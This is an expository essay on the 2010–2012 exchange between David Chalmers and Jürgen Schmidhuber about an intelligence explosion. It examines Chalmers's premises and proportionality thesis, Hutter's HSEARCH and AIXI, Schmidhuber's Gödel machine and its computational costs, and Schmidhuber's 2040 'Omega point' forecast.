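# Schmidhuber's "Philosophers &amp; Futurists, Catch Up!" and Chalmers's Reply

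## Chalmers's argument and the article that answered it

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, published a long analysis of the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway growth in intelligence. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had worked on self-improving programs since his student days, replied in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. Both men took such an "intelligence explosion" seriously, but Chalmers thought nobody was near the right algorithms, while Schmidhuber thought he and his colleagues had published the blueprint years before.

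### Good's idea

The usual source for the idea is the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers's quotation ends there and omits Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

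Good was not the first to have this idea. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments about AI risk, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's mechanism to a 1959 paper and quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. But Good's version includes the step that matters here, the loop in which each machine designs the next. Good gave no algorithm for this loop. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

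### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to turn Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used three labels. "AI" is machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is machine intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

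1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers called this rapid increase in intelligence the "singularity". Other writers use the word for several things, including an explosion in processing speed. Chalmers distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, since faster chips might help to design still faster chips without any machine becoming more intelligent in his sense.

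Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately did not define it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. He guessed that if something did block the explosion, the obstacle would most likely be motivational, with people or machines choosing not to build the next generation.

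Chalmers deliberately kept the time frames loose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He knew this was slow by the standards of the enthusiasts (Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030), but he thought the caution made the premises easier to defend. He said he himself would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

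Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that if the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, then the simulation will count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that its users can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible past a certain point either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible. If one of them yields AI, a better version of the same method should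 yield AI+.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise uses Good's loop. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the gap in intelligence between them. AI₀ was able to design something as intelligent as AI₁. Suppose that a system more intelligent than its creator by δ can design something more intelligent, by δ, than anything its creator could design. Then AI₁ can build an AI₂ at least δ more intelligent than itself, AI₂ can build AI₃ in the same way, and after enough steps the series reaches AI++.

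The middle supposition is what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Nearly all of the argument depends on it, and Chalmers listed three ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level. More intelligent systems might not be better designers. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next, then 2.5%. A steady 10% gain per generation multiplies intelligence a hundredfold in 49 generations, whereas gains that start at 10% and keep halving never raise it more than about 21% in total.

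The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. "10% more intelligent" means little without a scale, and Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted it to scales that roughly fit ordinary judgments of intelligence. He also gave a version that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires only a capacity that can be used to improve itself, for which he suggested programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about. If good programmers can write systems that program better than they do, and programming skill correlates with skill at certain kinds of reasoning, then those reasoning skills will explode too.

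Chalmers gave two brief reasons for the proportionality thesis. Human cognition is unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible, and small differences in ability among humans seem to make large differences in what they design. Turing gave the world the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak support for a claim about machines many steps above any human, and Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case. The commentators on his article mostly did not address the thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements converges to a limit, and Chalmers replied that his definitions already set a minimum size for each step, so the real dispute was whether the next step would always be available. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators, Schmidhuber included,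 had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument stood or fell with it.

### The two remarks about algorithms

Two of Chalmers's asides caught Schmidhuber's attention. The first was in the discussion of dates. Some forecasters had extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the brain. Chalmers thought this was a poor guide because the bottleneck was software. People had to find the right algorithms, he wrote, and "no-one has come close to finding them yet".

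The second comes some pages later, at the end of the case for the third premise, where Chalmers noted that the recursion need not start at the human level. A program far less intelligent than a person might be able to improve itself, or design a somewhat better program, and its successors might do the same. Repeating this process would lead through AI to AI+ and AI++ without anyone having to build a human-level machine directly. Chalmers was unsure whether any such program could exist, since humans are the clearest known case of a system able to amplify intelligence. In footnote 12 he gave a candidate, Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", a 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He called them "a theoretical example of self-improving systems at a level below AI", but added that nobody had yet implemented them and that large practical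 obstacles stood in the way of using them to reach AI. He also mentioned biological evolution as a less direct example.

Schmidhuber's reply joins the two remarks into a single quotation, but they serve different purposes in Chalmers's article. The first is a reason to distrust forecasts based on hardware. The second cites the Gödel machine in support of an intelligence explosion, as evidence that a self-improving system might start from very little. Joined, they sound like a single judgment that nobody has come close to the right algorithms and that the Gödel machine is a sub-AI curiosity that does not run. Chalmers also uses "below AI" as a technical term, meaning only that the system starts out short of average human intelligence.

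Still, the two disagree even without the splice. Anyone who believes that the general algorithm for self-improvement was published in 2003 will think "no-one has come close" is false in any context, and that a footnote is too little space for such an important result. Chalmers also knew of this line of research. He thanked Marcus Hutter for comments on his article, and Hutter's theory of universal AI was the other main support for Schmidhuber's case.

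### The symposium and Schmidhuber's ten pages

The exchange was part of a much larger one, which filled two special issues of the journal with Awret as guest editor. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that he and Chalmers settled on the plan at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. Chalmers counted 26 contributions. Nine contributors were academic philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Nick Bostrom, and eight were AI researchers, including Hutter, Kurzweil, McDermott and Schmidhuber. The others included an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist, a psychiatrist and two writers. Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to the main claim, and found about seven wholehearted sceptics and four authors who wholeheartedly thought a singularity likely: Hutter, Kurzweil, the physicist Frank Tipler,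 and Schmidhuber.

Schmidhuber (2012) agreed with the conclusion of Chalmers's article but made the sharpest complaint about it. Most of his ten-page article, *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!*, sets quotations from Chalmers beside his own replies. This format suits the corrections that make up much of the article, but it suits an argument with linked premises less well, because each quoted sentence appears without the reasoning around it.

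Schmidhuber's general criticism was that philosophers were going over "well-trodden topics of the previous millennium" when they should have been reading the technical results of the new one. He called the classic objections to machine intelligence "worn-out". Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and J. R. Lucas had argued in 1961 that this means no machine can match the human mind. Roger Penrose later argued that no computer could emulate human thought. John Searle held that a program might reproduce a person's behaviour without understanding anything.

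This has some force as a description of the philosophical literature, but less as a criticism of Chalmers, who had no more patience with these objections than Schmidhuber did. Chalmers said he had argued elsewhere that they fail, then took a few paragraphs to explain why his argument could go ahead even if they succeeded. If the brain relies on some exotic physical process, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same process. He answered Searle by stipulating that "intelligence" would mean intelligent behaviour, since a machine that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

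### Who had said it first

Schmidhuber also made three claims of priority. The most important concerns his 1987 diploma thesis. Genetic programming breeds computer programs by varying them and keeping the ones that do best. Schmidhuber (2020) explains in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* that the thesis applied this method to itself, so that the programs under selection were methods for breeding programs, with further levels above these. In a set of lecture slides, Schmidhuber (2017) contrasted Good's "informal remarks" with the thesis, which he called the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI".

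The contrast with Good is fair, since Good offered no mechanism, but the thesis supports a claim to an early design better than any claim to a working self-improving program. In the abstract of *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) named as one of his sources EURISKO, an earlier program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Schmidhuber had implemented a simple language that could refer to and extend itself, but he wrote that the results were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference" and that the computers available to him were clearly too weak to make such cases likely. He presented the work more as inspiration than as practical guidance.

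His second claim concerns simulated worlds, which Chalmers discussed both as a safe place to grow AI and as a possible description of our own situation. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, had described a very short program that computes every computable universe by running all possible programs in turns. It gives the first program every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on. This program is far shorter than one that computes a single universe picked at random, because most universes have no compact description. The paper also suggests that engineers might one day resurrect a person by recording the wiring of the brain and running it in a virtual paradise, an idea Schmidhuber credited to science fiction.

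That is close to "uploading", the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Schmidhuber's third complaint was that this idea too had older sources than Chalmers's readers might suppose. Chalmers had a partial defence. His 2010 article referred readers to his earlier paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), for the full argument about replacing neurons with chips one at a time, and that paper credited the scenario to Zenon Pylyshyn and others writing from 1980 onwards. But he had omitted some sources, and in his 2012 reply he apologised to Dennett for not citing a well-known 1978 story that bears on uploading.

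Chalmers had never claimed to be first. In footnote 7 he wrote that others had discussed his main themes many times before, and that he aimed to analyse them, perhaps strengthen their foundations, and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. Most of the priority claims therefore correct something he had not asserted. One complaint still stands, because Chalmers wrote that the earlier discussion had taken place mainly outside the universities, on internet forums and in popular books, and that the subject had not much interested academic AI researchers. Schmidhuber had been publishing on self-improving programs in academic venues for more than twenty years, and he believed that his results included the algorithms Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding.

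## Schmidhuber's case that the algorithms already exist

Schmidhuber based his answer to Chalmers on theorems that he and Marcus Hutter, then a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory, had published in the early 2000s. He did not number his premises, but his case runs roughly like this:

1. Computer scientists have written down algorithms that solve every well-defined problem, including the problem of improving the algorithm itself.
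2. These algorithms are provably optimal, in that no rival beats them by more than a small factor and a fixed cost.
3. Almost all problems are so large that the fixed cost makes no difference.
4. So the right algorithms for general AI exist, and Chalmers was wrong that nobody had come close.

### HSEARCH

Suppose someone has a slow but correct program for a problem, or only a formal statement of what counts as a correct answer, and wants the answer for one particular input x. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described a procedure that looks for faster programs while it is already working on x. Schmidhuber calls it HSEARCH. It divides the computer's time among three processes:

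- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs, shortest first. Whenever a proof ends with the statement that some program solves the problem for every input within some time bound, the process adds that program and its bound to a list.
- The second, also with 10%, works out what each bound on the list comes to for the actual input x. The program with the lowest bound so far becomes the favourite.
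- The third gets the remaining 80% and runs the favourite for 1 step, then 2, then 4, then 8, choosing the favourite afresh each time. When a run finishes, the process prints the answer and everything stops.

Because each run is twice as long as the one before, all the abandoned runs together take less time than the last one. Hutter proved that for any program p with a provable time bound, HSEARCH finishes within

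5 · t(x) + d · b(x) + c

steps. Here t(x) is the bound on p's running time, b(x) is the time needed to compute that bound, and d and c are constants that depend on p but not on x. Nobody needs to know p in advance. Hutter could reduce the 5 to just above 4, but no further. Schmidhuber's papers give a factor of at most 1 + ε, where ε is any positive number, however small. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, credits this improvement to a personal communication from Hutter in 2002. His summaries also leave out the middle term, which is usually harmless because most time bounds are quick to compute.

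Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knew whether there was a method that takes a multiple of n² log n. If there is one, and it has a suitable proof, HSEARCH already takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered it.

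The guarantee covers only programs that have a correctness proof. Hutter needed this restriction because some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones. The problem also needs a formal specification, and for poorly specified problems, Hutter wrote, the theorem "does not help at all". HSEARCH also can never put itself on its own list, because a proof that HSEARCH is correct would also prove the consistency of the proof system it uses, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. HSEARCH therefore improves the programs it runs but not its own search method.

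### AIXI

HSEARCH answers questions, whereas AIXI is Hutter's ideal solution to the problem of an agent that has to choose actions and collect rewards without knowing the rules of its surroundings. (Schmidhuber's 2012 article cites Hutter's book on AIXI but does not use the name.) AIXI gives every computable environment a starting weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. Simpler environments therefore start with more weight, and environments that predict the observations badly lose weight. At each step, AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture.

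No computer can run AIXI. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber attributes this to the infinitely many environments in the mixture. The weights can't be computed either, because finding the shortest program for something requires knowing which shorter candidates ever produce an output, and no general procedure can determine that. Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. It needs about t · 2^l steps for each action, so each extra bit of permitted program length doubles the number of steps.

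### The Gödel machine

HSEARCH and AIXItl both have a fixed search procedure that they cannot improve. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) set out to remove this last fixed part. A Gödel machine starts with two programs running in parallel. One is a problem solver that interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs that a change to the software would be worthwhile. The machine can overwrite both programs.

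The proof searcher works from axioms that the designers write in at the start. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's state. The environment axioms give whatever the designers know about how inputs depend on outputs, which may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions. Other axioms describe the machine's own initial code, and this involves no circularity, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. The utility axioms define success, normally as

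u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where s is the complete state of the machine, software included, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the environment axioms. Since t counts computing steps, hours spent looking for proofs use up the same lifetime as hours spent earning rewards.

The searcher does not go through proofs one by one as HSEARCH does. It tests short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of time that depends on its length, so a long proof with a simple pattern can turn up early. Such a program can also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*, into memory. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a valid inference, or an observation of the machine's own state. A checking routine then tests whether the last line has the form of the "target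 theorem":

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine runs the rewrite; otherwise it keeps its present software and continues searching. When the checking routine finds a proof of the inequality with time left before t₁, it sets the bit to 1 and starts switchprog, which may replace the solver, the searcher, or the axioms. Switchprog may also replace the utility function, but only if the change is better as measured by the old utility function.

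Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes one subroutine of the proof searcher run twice as fast. Suppose the machine has 10^15 steps left, the subroutine would use a tenth of them, and installing the faster version takes a million steps. The change then frees about 5 × 10^13 steps. The proof has to show that the freed steps are useful and which choice earns more reward, but not how much reward either choice earns. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which requires only that the change does no harm.

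His main result is the Global Optimality Theorem. If the axioms are consistent and can express the utility function, starting a rewrite found in this way has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The short proof relies on the fact that leaving the switchbit at 0 lets the searcher keep running, so the utility of that option already includes every better rewrite the searcher would find later. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not have proved it. Later changes need no separate theorem, because the utility of a rewrite covers everything the new software will do, including its own rewrites.

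Strictly, the last step of the proof needs axioms that are true as well as consistent. A consistent set of axioms can contain a false statement about the hardware or the environment, and the machine might then use it to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### Whether the machine will find a rewrite

The theorem compares a proved rewrite with further searching, but it does not guarantee that the machine will ever prove one. A Gödel machine that never finds a proof behaves like its initial problem solver, except that the search uses part of its computing time. The machine will therefore perform poorly if that solver is poor.

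Schmidhuber acknowledged this in 2003. Even with unlimited computing power, he wrote, the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and one can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. A realistic machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs require more time or memory than it has. He was not worried, because he thought people would be no better off than the machine where no such proof exists.

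That reply is weaker than it looks, because engineers routinely adopt improvements without proof. They try a change, measure the result, and keep it if it helps. Schmidhuber's own earlier self-modifying programs worked this way, undoing any change that had not been followed by faster reward. He could answer that a Gödel machine can reason about experiments too, since its axioms include probability theory and it needs to prove only that a change raises expected reward. But then the designers must supply axioms from which the machine can derive, within its lifetime, that good test results are a reason to expect good results later. Schmidhuber raises a version of this problem at the end of his paper, where he asks which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the searcher does not have to prove everything from scratch.

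### The size of the fixed cost

The main factor in Hutter's formula for the constant c in his theorem is 2 raised to the length in bits of the proof that the faster program is correct, because the search may have to go through every shorter proof first. A 1,000-bit proof would fit into 125 characters of text, which is very short for a proof about a computer program. There are about 2^1000, or 10^301, candidate proofs up to that length. The remaining factors multiply this number by roughly 10^8.

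Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of about 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of computer. At that speed, with one operation per candidate, a one-kilogram machine would need 10^250 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even if all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, about 10^53 kilograms, had been computing at the limit since the Big Bang, it would have tested only about 10^121 or 10^122 candidates. In a year, the one-kilogram machine could check every proof of up to about 190 bits, or 24 characters.

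Premise 3 treats this fixed overhead as negligible, and in one sense it is. A single type of problem, such as matrix multiplication, has infinitely many instances, and only finitely many are small enough for a given constant to matter. "Almost all" instances are therefore large, just as almost all whole numbers are greater than 10^301. But the n^2.81 method takes 10^301 steps only when the matrices have something like 10^107 rows, and nobody could store such a matrix, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Every instance that a person or a machine will ever meet is small enough for the constant to matter. The constant also differs from one type of problem to another and grows with the length of the proof, so there is no single size above which HSEARCH's overhead is negligible for every type of problem.

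Schmidhuber had made much the same point himself. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* he wrote that constants beyond 2^500 "do not even make sense within this universe", and that one may regard HSEARCH as an academic exercise showing how irrelevant such guarantees can be in practice. In 2003 he put the typical slowdown of HSEARCH and AIXItl at far more than 10^1000. In 2006 he repeated that the constant may be huge and that practical applications may not ignore it, and added that implementations of the Gödel machine "do not yet exist". The 2012 article is more favourable, but the word "almost" in its claim still excludes small problems. Hutter had similar doubts. He ended his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are fast or slow at practical sizes, and thought the known examples pointed to slow ones.

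Hutter suggested shrinking the constant with better theorem provers and with proof formats that are much quicker to check. Schmidhuber did it by reusing earlier solutions. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver first learned to write any number of 1s up to 30 followed by the same number of 2s, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Building on that solution, it found within a few more days a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. The program handled up to 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves. Reuse had made the search about 1,000 times faster. This is a real result on a toy problem, but a factor of 1,000 is only about 2^10, so it would reduce a search through 2^1000 candidates to one through about 2^990.

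The Gödel machine is Schmidhuber's more ambitious answer, since it can rewrite the searcher that causes the slowdown. But the original searcher has to find the first rewrite. Suppose the shortest program that writes the necessary proof has 20 instructions, drawn from a language of 50. The searcher gives that program about one part in 50^20, or 10^34, of its time. A supercomputer performing 10^18 operations per second would take about 300 million years to run one step of it. That is far better than 10^301, and good axioms could shorten the program further, but how to find those axioms is still unsolved.

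So the conclusion in step 4 follows only if "the right algorithms" means algorithms that would work given unlimited time. Chalmers had been discussing when computers as powerful as the brain would yield AI, and the answer to that question depends on the constants. Schmidhuber and Hutter did have a precise description of an ideal problem solver, which Schmidhuber thought could also be used to measure real ones.

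### Measuring intelligence

Schmidhuber held that intelligence can be measured objectively. This matters because Chalmers had conceded that "10% more intelligent" means little without a scale. The best-known formal measure comes from Shane Legg and Hutter. It multiplies the expected reward an agent would earn in each computable environment by the weight AIXI gives that environment, then adds up the results. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, scores also lie in that range, and AIXI gets the highest.

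The weights depend on K, the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs the programs. The choice of machine hardly matters for data compression and sequence prediction, because changing it alters the results only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

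Their main construction starts from any fixed computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. They add an environment that looks normal as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Then they choose a universal machine that gives this environment a very high starting weight. While the agent conforms, it never gets evidence against this environment. AIXI therefore expects almost no reward from deviating, and it conforms as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. When predicting bits, such an AIXI could keep getting only one in three right, which is worse than guessing.

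An AIXI built on one universal machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and doing nothing can score almost as high as possible if the measure uses a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

Two of the optimality results that Schmidhuber cited for AIXI in 2003 and 2006 also no longer support his case. One was Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent has this property when the class of environments includes all computable ones, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does. The other result, that AIXI's average reward approaches the best achievable, holds only for classes of environments in which some agent can achieve this, and no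 agent can do so across all computable environments. Premise 2 therefore holds for HSEARCH, on Hutter's terms, but not for AIXI. A Gödel machine whose environment axioms contained one of these bad sets of weights would have the same problem.

Leike and Hutter acknowledged that the universal machines in their examples are unnatural. A designer could choose a natural one instead, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal is to allow only machines that a standard reference machine can simulate with a short program, and vice versa. Leike pointed out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The measure is exact once someone has picked a machine, but picking one requires a judgment about which environments are simple, much as Chalmers relied on ordinary judgments of intelligence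 to choose his scale.

The Legg–Hutter measure also has a ceiling, because no agent can outscore AIXI. A section of Hutter's own contribution to the symposium, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), discusses whether intelligence is bounded. According to the economist Robin Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity*, Hutter was unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, rather than just faster at thinking, but he was sure that there was plenty of room for improvement overall. The first way Chalmers thought his proportionality thesis might fail was that intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level. The measure cannot show how close people are to the limit, because nobody can compute AIXI's score or a human's.

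## Chalmers's reply, the Omega point and the question of when

Chalmers answered all 26 contributions in one long article and gave Schmidhuber a single paragraph. He had counted Schmidhuber among the four contributors who wholeheartedly expected a singularity. The paragraph comes right after his reply to another ally, the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that the laws of physics require artificial intelligence to steer the final collapse of the universe. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to judge the physics, but he found gaps in the argument. For example, an AI no smarter than a human might be able to do the steering.

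In replying to Schmidhuber, Chalmers again said he lacked expertise, but this time he did not look for gaps. He summarised Schmidhuber as saying that people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research was nearly there and Gödel machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers wrote that past experience was a reason for some caution about bold claims by AI researchers "advocating their own frameworks". He also hesitated because the implementation of Gödel machines lagged so far behind the theory. He asked for evidence that an implementation capable of setting off a full intelligence explosion was likely to be practically possible "within the next century, say".

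The remark about researchers and their frameworks is a reasonable rule of thumb for someone who cannot check the mathematics, but it counts equally against bold claims that are true. The point about implementation is stronger because both men accepted the underlying fact. Schmidhuber (2012) wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History: Update of 2012* that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist and would probably need a thoughtful choice of axioms and proof searcher. Chalmers did not mention the main reason implementation lagged, the enormous fixed amount of computation needed to search for proofs, which would have made his doubt much harder to answer.

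Chalmers's first premise required human-level AI only within centuries, so a Gödel machine that worked in 2100 would have supported both his argument and Schmidhuber's. Chalmers could have used the theorems as extra support but chose not to.

### Whether the Gödel machine supports the proportionality thesis

Chalmers had just regretted that no commentator examined the proportionality thesis, his claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought judging it would take careful reflection on "the structure of intelligence space", roughly which designs a given designer can reach. He hoped that more intelligent designers would leap from hill to hill in this space, whereas simpler methods only climb the hill they start on.

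He also repeated a parody of Good's argument that he had heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. These activities include training teachers, so superteachers would train still better ones and set off a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted this, partly because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and partly because the human brain may impose limits. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to explain why designing AI is different.

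Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine's rewrites as globally optimal, with "no local maxima", but his theorem doesn't guarantee leaps between hills. It covers only the choice of each rewrite, not how large the improvement will be or how many more will follow.

In Schmidhuber's own example of a useful rewrite, the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine that would use a tenth of its remaining lifetime, which saves 5% of that lifetime. Doubling the speed again would save 2.5%, and a third time 1.25%. If each change takes a million steps to install, about 26 doublings in a row would be worth making, and together they would save less than 10% of the remaining lifetime. These are the diminishing returns that Chalmers feared, yet each rewrite could pass the machine's proof requirement. Other rewrites might bring growing returns. The theorem holds in both cases, so it is not evidence for the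 proportionality thesis.

### How Schmidhuber reached 2040

Schmidhuber expected to wait much less than a century. Schmidhuber had set out his date in 2006, in the paper he later updated, and had borrowed Teilhard de Chardin's name for it, the Omega point. He had noticed that each major breakthrough in computing seemed to come about twice as fast as the one before. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage conceived the program-controlled computer roughly two centuries later. After about another century came Gödel's and Turing's theories and Konrad Zuse's working computers. Half a century after that, in 1990, Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web. If the gaps keep halving, the dates converge:

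1990 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 2040

A series of this kind always ends as long after its latest event as that event came after the previous one, so the end date depends only on the dates of the last two events. The series ends in 2039 if the earlier of the two is Zuse's computer of 1941, and in 2049 if it is Gödel's theorem of 1931.

Schmidhuber expected that by 2040 individual machines would approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined, provided hardware kept improving at its usual pace. He was convinced that software would keep up, which Chalmers doubted. He became a little more careful between the two versions. In 2006 he expected the next radical change by 2015 and wrote that the series "should converge" between 2030 and 2040. In 2012 he expected the next change before 2020 and posed the convergence around 2040 as a question.

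He then extended the pattern to all of human history, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 2⁹ lifetimes, or 40,960 years, before that date. Agriculture came 2⁷ lifetimes before it, writing came 2⁶ lifetimes before it, and the first commercial computers and spacecraft came one lifetime before it. For half a lifetime before 2040, around 2000, he listed the Web and the mathematical theory of universal AI, and asked whether people would one day consider that theory a milestone. For an eighth of a lifetime before, around 2030, he asked whether practical Gödel machines would start a "runaway evolution" of self-improving superminds.

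Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of not much more than 10%, but some entries span more time than that. The entry at 2³ lifetimes falls in 1400, with a margin of about 64 years, yet it covers the Mongol empire, the Renaissance, the printing press and the Reformation, which began in 1517. With entries this broad, a historian could fit many other series to the same past.

Schmidhuber raised the best objections himself. He was born in 1963 and could not expect to live long past 2040, so he admitted that he might be picking out patterns that suited his wish to see the Omega point. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who noted the printing press around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. By the same arithmetic, the historian would have expected history to converge in 1540. He suggested that people may give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches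 of the past, which would make the recent past look crowded with important events in any century. He offered no way to tell whether the pattern came from history or from memory. He ended the paper there, though he also remarked that after 10,000 years of civilisation an error of a few decades would hardly matter.

The 2012 version appeared in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* with two published comments. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, admitted he had not tried to follow all the mathematics. He paid little attention to the dates and asked what the results had to do with intelligence. He wrote that Schmidhuber's repeated reports of beating rival programs gave an outsider no feel for the tasks, and that reading handwriting was no step towards the abilities of squirrels, nest-building birds or toddlers. He said a robot that could build a model crane from Meccano parts by looking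 at a picture would impress him.

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello were harsher. They accused Schmidhuber of choosing milestones to suit his own kind of AI. Like Chalmers, they argued that the difficulty lay in finding the right programs, not in building faster computers. As evidence they cited automatic programming, which they called "wholly and embarrassingly stalled", and they dismissed the idea that machines wrote the world's ingenious programs with "Machines? Ha." Their description of automatic programming was fair in 2012, but it is now the most outdated part of their comment.

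Schmidhuber was bolder in a 2011 interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Asked how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would modify itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days, he answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his group's own work "seems to be almost there". His examples were the Gödel machine, universal AI, and programs that invent their own problems to solve. He said the only reason not to quit computer science at once was that many real-world problems are so small that these methods' fixed computational overhead still matters. He thought scaled-down versions might soon run at a few trillion instructions per second, which he considered roughly the power of a human brain.

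"Almost there" is hard to reconcile with the fact that nobody had managed to build such a machine. Chalmers and Schmidhuber both believed in a singularity, but their timelines were further apart than that suggests. Chalmers had written in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, so he doubted that the process would even have begun by 2040, when Schmidhuber thought it might be reaching its climax.

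### From proofs to tests

Most of the progress since then has come from neural networks, which Schmidhuber's 2012 update discussed second, after the universal problem solvers. He described them as "already quite practical, non-optimal and non-universal". These programs learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, with no proof that any adjustment will help. His laboratory's networks had won seven international competitions since 2009, and one of them misread 0.56% of traffic signs, compared with 1.16% for people. Today's large language models are also neural networks, though of a design introduced in 2017.

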